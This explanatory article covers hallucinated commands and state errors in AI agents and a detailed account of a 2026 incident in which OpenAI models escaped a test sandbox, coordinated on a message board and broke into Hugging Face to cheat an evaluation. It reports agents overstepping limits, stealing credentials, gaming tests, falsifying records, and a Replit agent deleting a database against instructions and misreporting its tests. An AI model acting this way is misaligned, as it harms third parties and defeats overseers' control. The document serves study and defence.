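# Hallucinated commands and repeated steps in autonomous AI agents, and why unreliable agents can still cause serious harm

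## How an agent acts and what can go wrong at each step

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can take actions. A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. In an agent, some of that output requests an action, such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a web page. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop".

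Agents now modify code, manage databases and coordinate long workflows, often without anyone approving each step. They can finish technical work that takes a skilled person many hours. While doing so, they may also issue nonsensical commands, repeat completed steps, or continue from incorrect assumptions about the situation.

### One task, step by step

Suppose someone asks an agent to move the files in a folder called "reports" into a new folder called "archive" and confirm that the move worked. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles requests, and most other agents follow the same pattern.

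The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt, which is a text containing the user's request and a list of available tools. In Codex, the prompt also lists the agent's working folder and the folders it may write to. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which generates a response one token, or short piece of text, at a time. The response is either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for an action. For the folder task, a sensible first response is a tool call to list the files in "reports".

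The harness runs that command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The prompt now includes the file names, so the model can generate a command to create the new folder, then one to move the files, then one to list the contents of "archive" and check the result. Each command takes another pass through the loop. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as a report that all twelve files are now in "archive".

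The model works only from the text in its prompt, not from the disk itself. In Codex, the harness sends the conversation so far with every request because the server does not keep it between requests. If an output comes back blank or garbled, the model has to continue from a faulty record.

The last step can also go wrong, because the harness stops when the model writes a closing message, whether or not the files have moved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A booking agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. In the folder task, the outcome is what "archive" contains, and an agent that skips the final folder listing can confirm a move that never happened.

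### Where the three failures enter

The model can hallucinate a command when it writes a tool call. It might add an option that the move program does not have, or name a file that appeared in no listing. The model produces such a command in the same way as a correct one, and a harness that does not check it will run it. Often the computer returns an error message, which goes into the prompt, and the model tries something else, so the mistake wastes one pass through the loop. The mistake does more harm if the invented name matches something real, because the command can then run without an error.

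An agent can repeat a step when the model receives a command's result and has to decide what to do next. In spring 2025, a user of the coding tool Cursor described an example in a forum post, *AI sometimes thinks terminal commands didn't succeed when they did*. The agent would move or rename files successfully, treat the command as a failure and try again in a different form, so the operation sometimes ran twice. The user also noticed that the window showing the command's output was sometimes empty although the command had worked, and suspected a connection. One forum post cannot establish the cause, but a blank output would leave a model unable to tell success from failure, and the fault would then lie partly in the harness.

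A state misjudgement can occur whenever the agent relies on something false about its surroundings. Calling this a "belief" need only mean that the agent acts as if a false statement were true. The best-known example is again a folder move. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates it to 21 July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, had asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one.

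WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) recounts how the agent made a reasonable plan to create a new folder and then move the files into it. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent never listed the directory to check that the folder existed. It went on as though the command had succeeded and issued the moves one after another. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file instead, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, leaving only the last. The account is Gupta's own, though he also published what he presented as the full record of the session.

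WinBuzzer describes the file operations as hallucinated, but the commands in Gupta's account were real and correctly written. The premise behind them was false, which makes the case a state misjudgement. The Cursor agent made the opposite mistake, taking a success for a failure, so it repeated a step. One episode can therefore fall into both categories, since "repeated step" describes what an agent did and "state misjudgement" describes what it wrongly assumed.

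Gupta's case also shows how an error grows. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a chapter on the reliability of agents, describes how a small mistake early in a long task can cascade through the later steps without the user noticing. Here, the agent missed one failure and then caused the damage through a series of moves, each of which would have been correct if the folder had existed.

### Memory and boundaries

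A task with a dozen files is short, but with ten thousand files in forty folders, the text that the harness resends on every pass can become too long for the model's context window. The context window, which serves as the agent's working memory, is the maximum number of tokens the model can read and write in one call. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single request, enough to fill the window.

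Recall problems start before the context window is full. According to Anthropic, every model gradually gets worse at recalling information from its context as the amount of text grows, though some decline less sharply than others. An early line recording that the agent has finished folder seven may still be in the prompt but affect the next action less than it should.

When the context window is filling up, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise its own history, keeping details such as design decisions and unresolved bugs and discarding redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive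 compaction can drop details that turn out to matter later. In the large folder job, a summary might record that most folders are done but not which ones, so the agent would have to look again or guess.

Agents have more trouble keeping track of work that spans several sessions. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Many harnesses therefore let the agent keep notes in a file and read them later, which helps as long as the notes are accurate.

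The harness therefore affects how the agent behaves. It controls what the model reads, and its designers build in assumptions about the model's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so the engineers added resets to the harness. They also warn that such assumptions become outdated as models improve. When an agent repeats a step or stops halfway, the cause may be the model, the harness, or a poor fit between them.

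A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can affect, but it doesn't make the commands more sensible. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes limits on which files the agent can change and which servers it can reach. Both are necessary, since an agent with open network access could send private files out, and one with unrestricted access to the file system could undo the network limits. The sandbox must also cover every way the agent can act. In Codex, for instance, the built-in sandbox applies only to the tool that runs shell commands, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

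### Mistakes, bad goals and broken rules

An agent that destroys files may have made an execution error, in which it had the right goal but took the wrong action, as in Gupta's case. It may instead have had a bad goal, which can cause the same harm even if the agent carries out every action correctly. Or it may have broken a rule deliberately, meaning that the rule was in its context and applied to the action, but the agent went against it, perhaps to finish a legitimate task.

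A rough way to tell these failures apart is to ask whether better information would have prevented them. If the Gemini agent had recognized that the folder was missing, it would presumably have created one. Better information would only make an agent with a bad goal more effective, and it wouldn't stop a rule-breaking agent, which already had the information that mattered.

Anthropic drew up a similar list of four causes for a mode of Claude Code in which a second model screens actions before they run. One, as the blog gu-log (2026) summarises it, is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the task and tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a credential it has found. Another is an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for one set aside for testing. The other two are prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a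 file or web page to redirect the agent, and a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic wrote that it did not then see in practice. The safeguard responds to all four by blocking the action. This is sensible, because deleting a database does the same damage whatever the cause.

Real incidents seldom fit just one entry. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, another Cursor user reported asking an agent to move a folder to a different drive. The move succeeded. The agent then tried to delete the empty original, which the user had not requested, but misplaced quotation marks made the command apply to the whole main drive, and about 200 gigabytes were lost. The agent both took an unrequested step and made an error in carrying it out, and the error would have done nothing without that step. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent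 had a bad goal.

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of a company run by Jason Lemkin, despite instructions that forbade it. According to WinBuzzer, the agent had also made up data and misreported its tests, though Lemkin eventually recovered what he had lost. The outcome alone is not enough to tell which of these failures came from confusion.

Security testing makes the sorting harder still, because the agent has been told to attack something, and a mistake about which systems belong to the test can lead it to attack others without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during such tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment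 in the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That intrusion included both expert work and incoherent commands.

### Capability and reliability

An agent can be capable but unreliable, because these are separate properties. Its capability is what it can achieve in at least some of its attempts. Its reliability is how dependably it succeeds and how limited its failures are. Anthropic expresses the difference as two questions a developer might ask about the same task, "Can we do this at all?" and "Can we still do this reliably?"

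An agent can succeed at a task and later fail at the same task. Xing and Lin list several reasons, including randomness in how a model generates text, instructions that leave too much open, and tools such as search engines that return different results on different days.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four parts. For the folder task, these are whether the agent gets the same result each time it runs, whether it copes when the user words the request differently or a tool returns an error, whether its stated confidence helps indicate when it has failed, and how bad its failures are. The last part matters here because a success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that fails by leaving a file behind from one that fails equally often by overwriting all of them.

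Rabanser and colleagues argue that all four parts are independent of raw capability, so a very capable agent can be unreliable and a less capable one can be dependable within its range. How much unreliability matters depends on whether someone reviews the agent's work. Their example is an agent that succeeds at nine tasks in ten and fails unpredictably at the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone.

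An agent that makes frequent errors may still cause serious harm. Errors compound, so long and demanding tasks such as a break-in should be the least likely to succeed. But as the folder task shows, an invented option usually wastes only one pass through the loop, and the agent can then try again. Mistakes can also do harm directly, as when Gupta lost his files because the agent was wrong. How much protection poor reliability offers depends largely on how often an error ends a run instead of delaying it, and on how much damage a wrong action can do before anyone steps in.

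## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company did not yet know which model had powered the attack. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI had been putting the models through a cybersecurity test, and they had found a way out of it and attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

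The mix of expert hacking and nonsense in the records makes the case a good test of how much protection an agent's unreliability offers.

### From a test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, gives a model 898 tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. OpenAI said in a technical report on 26 August that it had run the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also available to the public, and on a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The company had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work to measure the most the models could do.

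Each run had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection. The agents could still fetch software packages from a server inside OpenAI's research network, and they used that server to get out of the sandbox.

In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving notes for one another on the server. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator rights over it, and by 4 July their traffic was so heavy that the server stopped working. OpenAI took it offline the next day, brought up a rebuilt version on 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July.

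Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server. By that evening they had set up a new message board on it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt of METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, traced what happened next from the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that the agents that came across the board had usually received an impossible task and were looking for a way to cheat.

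On 9 July, agents took control of a test environment run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as their base outside OpenAI. The next day, one agent found working credentials of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent used a malicious dataset to make a Hugging Face server return internal data, including production credentials. By about four that afternoon, another agent was running its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, agents had administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

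The attack then slowed, apparently for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face's defences. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped simultaneously. All eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the most important coordinators were inactive by early that day. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed the runs, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them attributed the resulting error to maintenance or an overloaded service and waited for the service to recover.

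According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of the worker processes that handle datasets in Hugging Face's production systems. They gained full control of at least one production server, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. They also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. On the last day they altered a private code repository and submitted the change as a draft, but it never reached the released software.

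Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and said that the company's published software was clean. The company was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. In late July, Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, wrote for the security training organisation SANS that Hugging Face had said the agents took no user data. That claim now looks too broad, because OpenAI's August report mentions a 731-megabyte private file that an agent downloaded from a user's account.

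It is less clear what the agents gained. Hugging Face's July timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, calls the intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" and describes a search for reference solutions. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating, but think most cared more about how the test was scored, about which the agents held a false belief. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scoring software and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the two motives clearly overlapped.

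iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that the agents obtained partial answers to CyberGym, a related test, instead of the ExploitGym answers they were looking for. They also had not found a general way to fool the scoring by 13 July. OpenAI wrote that the agents "successfully completed its objectives", but although they broke in, they did not achieve the purpose of the break-in.

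### How large the attack was

Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that took place between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. According to an extract in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, they rebuilt these from logs on a code sandbox the attacker had used and sorted them into about 6,280 groups, which they called clusters. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

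| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through computing clusters and the network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

About 44 per cent of the actions took place on 11 July. The writer Philipp Dubach notes that the agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems that day. The 4,914 actions of the first two days were therefore preparation, although the total is often taken as a count of actions inside Hugging Face.

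Wijk and colleagues counted the agents involved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs. Roughly 1,200 agents found the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 60 per cent of the traffic concerned Hugging Face.

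Public accounts in July described a single attacker. Hugging Face had noticed "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", but its timeline described one autonomous agent that drew on several OpenAI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first disclosed the message board on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference. The two long reports of 26 August added the details.

The correction changes how to interpret the log's repeated steps and swings between brilliance and gibberish. They would make a lone attacker look confused, but several hundred agents with separate memories could leave the same log even if no agent repeated a step.

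The companies also revised other points. OpenAI, for example, later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such revisions are not a failure of public reporting as long as the companies date them, but that silently changing the claims would be.

The accounts still draw on different evidence. Hugging Face worked from the actions it recovered and could not see the message board, which was on OpenAI's server. OpenAI had far more evidence, but it was describing its own failures. The two timelines also don't fully agree. According to Dubach's reading of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents ran their first recovered command with full control of an outside sandbox at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI first confirms that the agents had full control of the Modal environment, apparently the same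 sandbox, at 11:34.

Wijk and colleagues had the closest view of the agents, with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, their inquiry stopped at 13 July, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Because most transcripts were extremely long, they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A small share of the agents had also falsified minor parts of their own records. The broad numbers are probably sound, since the investigators could trace messages to the runs that wrote them, but individual anecdotes deserve more caution.

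### Skill and noise in the same records

Few people dispute that the attack was skilful. The software developer Simon Willison, who read Hugging Face's timeline when it appeared, called the attack "very sophisticated" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026). The agents found unreported weaknesses in the package server and in Hugging Face's systems, and combined them with stolen credentials to move from one system to the next.

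Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) documents the noise best. The alliance, a non-profit industry body, released the document on 27 July with input from nearly 700 chief information security officers, the executives in charge of security at their organisations. In a press release the next day, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) presented it as emergency guidance. Few of those executives are likely to have handled the logs themselves. Their observations predate the August disclosures and come largely from Hugging Face's responders, who reviewed the text.

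The first sign on their list is parallel execution, in which the attacker tried many paths at once. Hugging Face's responders had seen this in the action log by 16 July, and the message board later confirmed it from the attacker's side. Wijk and colleagues found that agents split the work into "lanes" and that a few coordinators assigned other agents to them.

The security chiefs also reported that malformed and pointless commands routinely followed skilled technical moves. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* adds that most of the 17,600 actions failed. That count doesn't measure how many commands were hallucinated, because correctly written requests to a locked system also fail, and human intruders make plenty of those. A merged log also can't show whether the same agent wrote both the expert commands and the broken ones.

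The logs contained thousands of lines of incoherent, hallucinated text, and Lee describes responders working through events full of "agent monologues". The security chiefs regarded this output as specific to this attack and suspected a fault in the harness or in how the model generated text. They advised defenders to dismiss malformed commands as routine agent noise but to look closely at hallucinated text like this.

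Some of the apparent gibberish may have meant something. On the message board, agents wrote in capitals and abbreviations joined by underscores. One plea for help with an unsolvable task ended "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". Other agents understood such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks. Over a million other entries were fragments of encoded files. All these entries were on OpenAI's server, not in Hugging Face's logs, so they cannot explain the lines that responders found in those logs, but they show how easily an outsider could mistake meaningful entries for nonsense.

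The responders also saw agents repeat actions that had already succeeded. The security chiefs thought parallel copies had most likely lost track of one another's work. The board provides some evidence for this, since one coordinating agent complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts".

The last sign was that the agents chose routes no human would take. They tried to solve the benchmark using Hugging Face's own infrastructure as part of their control system, an approach the security chiefs considered inefficient and clumsy. OpenAI described another of the agents' roundabout routes more favorably, as "creative use" of public tools. An agent can easily follow a detour that would exhaust a human's patience, so a route's inefficiency is a poor guide to whether it will work.

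The August material adds coordination failures that the July observers could not have seen. One agent announced a high-stakes step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another mixed up two names, posted as a different agent, and set off an action by mistake. A third found that something had changed a file it had asked the others to leave alone. These mistakes wasted effort and sometimes ruined other agents' work, but they did not stop the attack.

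### Whether the noise gave the agents away

Clumsy intruders can be easier to catch, and these agents set off alarms repeatedly. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected them scanning the research network. A week later, their traffic crashed the package server, which led to a second investigation. At Hugging Face, an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals, and the company began responding before OpenAI contacted it. The agents were also careless with encryption keys, which later helped investigators work out what they had done.

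Defenders can also plant fake credentials and fake systems around a network in advance, which Lee recommends because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. An agent that probes indiscriminately is likely to try them. A legitimate user has no reason to touch a fake credential, so a single attempt to use one is a clear warning, whereas a failed login can have many causes.

OpenAI's responders traced the alert of 27 June to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests two days later, while the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of what the message board meant. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging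 Face breach* (Axios, 2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

Responders had therefore noticed the agents' noisy activity two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. But the activity had an innocent explanation because the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, where network scanning that would look alarming in an accounts department is fairly normal.

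OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert that led to its discovery came on 19 July, six days after the cut-off, and concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own network. The next day the company asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. Matching evidence linked the two investigations, and the agents' odd behaviour had little to do with it.

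Hugging Face did better, but the agents still had about two and a half days inside its systems. Lee explains that their early reconnaissance produced many weak signals, each too minor to escalate on its own. The break-in also happened on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that it did not always do so before. Even prompt responders would have had little time, because the agents went from a single worker process to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours.

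Noise also makes it harder to see what an intruder has achieved. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits told reporters that recognising a sophisticated attack used to be the hard part, and that "now the hard part may be pulling the real attack out of the noise". A few hundred useful actions are difficult to find among thousands of failures, even if the agents never intended the failures as cover. This makes the advice to dismiss malformed commands risky, since a broken command and a successful one may be minutes apart in the same attempt.

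AI can take over much of the sorting. Hugging Face used its own agents to read more than 17,000 recorded events, and they finished in hours what it said would normally take days. Commercial models' safety filters had first blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender submitting attack commands from an attacker, so the responders switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines. Wijk and colleagues found that one of their own analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Defenders who use agents to investigate attacks by other agents may therefore introduce some of the same errors into their work.

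On balance, the agents' clumsiness helped people notice that something was happening, but it did much less to help them understand or stop it. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring, which scans agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim concerns a replay of a known event. If it is right, the monitoring would have caught the agents because they discussed their actions openly, not because they made frequent mistakes.

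The limited advantage that noise gave defenders may not last. The security chiefs cautioned that their observations might not hold for future attacks, as models and harnesses improve or experienced people direct the agents. There were hints of this during the incident. Over four days, agents on the board worked out rules for who owned a piece of shared work and who could veto a change. They set up personal mailboxes, and after the case of mistaken identity some began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them. Nobody had given the agents these rules, and they followed them unevenly.

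### The cost of the clean-up

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses the agents had used, replaced its credentials and tore down the affected computing clusters. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. According to iTnews, responders take the same steps after many break-ins, but the scale here was much larger.

Much of the rebuilding dealt with harmless code. The agents had scattered pieces of benchmark code across the network, left over from exercises in which a program has to break into a practice target. The pieces looked very much like rootkits to the responders. Rootkits are malicious programs that hide deep inside a system to preserve an intruder's access. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about, and that the work took longer than expected.

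Direct destruction accounted for little of Hugging Face's costs. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, Fortune (2026) reported in July. The Next Web adds that every destructive cloud command ran only as a dry run, which shows what a command would do without executing it. The agents did make real changes elsewhere, such as the edit to the private code repository, so the responders could not assume that everything else was intact, and Hugging Face had to pay to work out which of thousands of traces mattered.

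Lee thinks rebuilding was the right choice because the alternative was to reconstruct the attack from records that the attacker had partly invented. An incident at OpenAI supports his view. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. Some leftovers were therefore dangerous, and responders did not have time to separate them from the harmless ones.

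OpenAI also had to clean up its own systems. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The company then began to rebuild the affected computing cluster and its databases, and blocked ExploitGym from running. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

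## How agents come to issue hallucinated commands

The malformed commands in Hugging Face's logs came from an attack, but coding agents write similar ones while fixing bugs. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, from a collection published in 2024. They confirmed 9,595 tool calls that relied on something missing, such as a file at the wrong path or a function the program never defined. These made up about 8 per cent of all calls, and 44 per cent of the runs contained at least one. Newer models seem to do better. An automatic check flagged 79 of 475 runs with Qwen3.8, or about one in six, although it misses some cases.

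### Writing a likely command

A model writes a command one token at a time. For each token, it calculates how likely every possible next token is, based on the text in its prompt and the patterns it learned in training, and the software picks from the likely ones. This calculation does not include checking the contents of a folder or a command's manual.

Suppose the prompt shows a Python project and a request to run its tests. The model writes the name of the usual test program, then "tests/", because many projects keep their tests in a folder of that name. It then adds "test_main.py", a likely continuation, and the harness runs the command. If this project keeps its tests somewhere else, the mistake goes unnoticed until the command returns an error. A folder listing earlier in the prompt would have made the correct path more likely, but would not have guaranteed it.

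In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how strong these habits are. They gave six models 300 requests without any list of tools and sampled ten answers to each request. On average, 61 to 78 per cent of a model's answers to a request named the same tool.

The habit causes few errors when the real tool has the expected name. In a separate test, GPT-6.1 Sol called a missing or wrong tool in 3.9 per cent of cases under the original names. When the researchers renamed the correct tool, for example from "book_flight" to "trip_reservation", but left its description unchanged, the error rate rose to 19.6 per cent. Kimi K3's error rate rose from 4.9 to 26.7 per cent. Both models ran without extended reasoning, which might have prevented some of these errors.

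The prompt always included the new name, but the models often wrote the wrong one anyway. In two smaller models, the researchers could tell from the internal activity, with about 86 per cent accuracy, whether the tool list clashed with the model's habit, so these models represented the clash in some form.

Training a model out of this is hard. Qi and colleagues tested five published remedies on six versions of the tool list. All five reduced errors on the version used to tune them, but none lowered the average across all six, apparently because they had strengthened the model's existing habits. The researchers' own remedy, which directs more of the model's attention to the tool list when it detects a clash, reduced errors on every version. But it needs access to the model's internals, which most people who build agents on commercial models don't have. Their agents may work well in one harness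 but become much worse after someone renames the tools.

### Errors, wrong effects and invented results

Shan and colleagues give a precise definition of the mistake. Every action *a* takes certain things for granted about the state *s* of the computer, for instance that a file exists. If φ(*a*) is the set of those assumptions, then

H(*a*, *s*) = { *p* in φ(*a*) : *p* is false in *s* }

is the set of false ones, and the call is hallucinated if H contains anything at all. The definition ignores whether the agent had good reason to expect the file, so a sensible guess at a path counts if it turns out wrong. It also leaves open what happens next, and that determines the cost.

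An agent archiving a folder of reports might issue a command that fails, such as one with a "--tidy" option that the move program does not have. The program returns an error and nothing moves. The agent might also issue a misdirected command by guessing that last year's reports are in "reports-old" and moving that folder, which exists but holds a colleague's drafts. The computer reports success. Or the agent might invent a result, writing that "reports" holds twelve files without having listed them, and copy that number into an email two steps later.

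Whether a mistaken command fails or acts on the wrong target can depend on luck. In an example from Shan and colleagues, an agent wants to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file and types both numbers after the search term. The tool treats "100" as a file name, finds no such file and rejects the call. If a file with that name had existed, the tool would have searched it and given the agent a believable answer about the wrong file.

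An agent can often recover from a failed command because, as in the folder task, the error message lets it try again. Shan and colleagues could trace what followed 1,606 of these failures. In 70 per cent of cases the agent later got the command right, after a median of three steps and about 22,400 tokens. Nearly a third of successful runs in the collection contained a hallucinated call. In the other 30 per cent of traced cases the agent never retried the command, and it typically carried on for another 18 steps before failing the task. The hallucinated command may not have caused that failure, since an agent already confused about the task might both invent a name and fail to retry the command.

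Misdirected commands and invented results produce no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider. They are also missing from the 8 per cent figure, because Shan and colleagues started their search from error messages. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tested eight models on 750 tasks that required an agent to gather evidence on websites and then choose. In 12.6 per cent of runs, the agent supported its final decision with made-up facts, which gives a partial measure of how often agents invent results.

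*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, distinguishes several kinds of invented result: a made-up value such as an ID number, a claim that a file exists when it doesn't, a claim to have taken an action that the agent never took, and a false report that the task is complete. Once any of these is in the prompt, the model reads it alongside genuine output and writes a next step consistent with it.

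### Freezing the moment of decision

Hallucinations are hard to study in live runs because the same agent may take a different route through the same task each time. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by freezing runs at the point where a mistake is likely.

The researchers let agents work in simulated offices, websites and software projects. From the records, they picked moments when an agent faced a situation known to cause errors but had enough information to avoid them. They saved the model's full input at each of these moments and used another model, o4-mini, to write variations. Each model under test then received the same saved text and had to produce only the next action. o4-mini also classed that action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated.

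In one test, the agent had asked a colleague for a list of people at a meeting, and the colleague asked which department had organised it, which the prompt did not specify. DeepSeek-chat replied that it was the engineering department. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised that the information was missing and asked the user.

The benchmark sorts hallucinated actions by whether they contradict the task instructions, the history of the run, or what the agent can currently observe. It covers some repeated steps and state misjudgements as well as hallucinated commands. For example, redoing a finished step contradicts the history, and wrongly assuming that a page has changed contradicts what the agent can observe.

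Overall, models hallucinated in 26 to 44 per cent of the frozen moments. The rate was 35 to 65 per cent when the user had asked for something impossible, such as filling in a field that the page did not have, but no more than 15 per cent when the trap was a distracting pop-up. These rates are mainly of historical interest because the newest models tested date from the first half of 2025. They also cover only moments chosen for being risky, so we can infer little from them about how often an agent meets such moments. The judge agreed with human reviewers on only about 76 per cent of a sample of 160, so small differences between models mean little.

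When a button or a reply was missing, models tended to invent one and carry on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on conversations causes this by encouraging models to give plausible answers. A chat user can ignore a bad guess, but an agent's harness acts on it.

A single moment from a run does not show what a mistake leads to, and research in 2026 has moved on to whole runs. For *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), including two of the MIRAGE-Bench researchers, collected more than 3,100 runs to study where long tasks break down. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can find the step at which a finished run went wrong. In one of their examples, an agent mixes up three regions labelled X, Y and Z in its first step, then passes the error to a Python program, which works as written and returns a wrong answer.

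The best of 13 models found the step responsible for the hallucination in 41 per cent of runs that contained one. Tool-use mistakes were the hardest to trace, and no commercial model found more than about 19 per cent of them. GPT-5 located 40 per cent of the errors in runs of up to five steps but only 24 per cent in runs of eleven or more. The researchers had removed runs on which four models agreed, so their collection is harder than a typical one. Human reviewers initially chose the same step only 78 per cent of the time. Someone who learns that an agent's answer is wrong may therefore still struggle to tell which of its other results to trust.

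### Invented package names

When an agent hallucinates the name of a software package, the error can go from harmless to dangerous without any change in the model. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that a programmer or an agent installs by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name on either, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

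If a model invents a package name, the install command fails and does little harm unless a stranger has registered that name, in which case it installs the stranger's code. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that attackers can collect the names that popular models often invent and register them in advance, a practice known as slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. They found that 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

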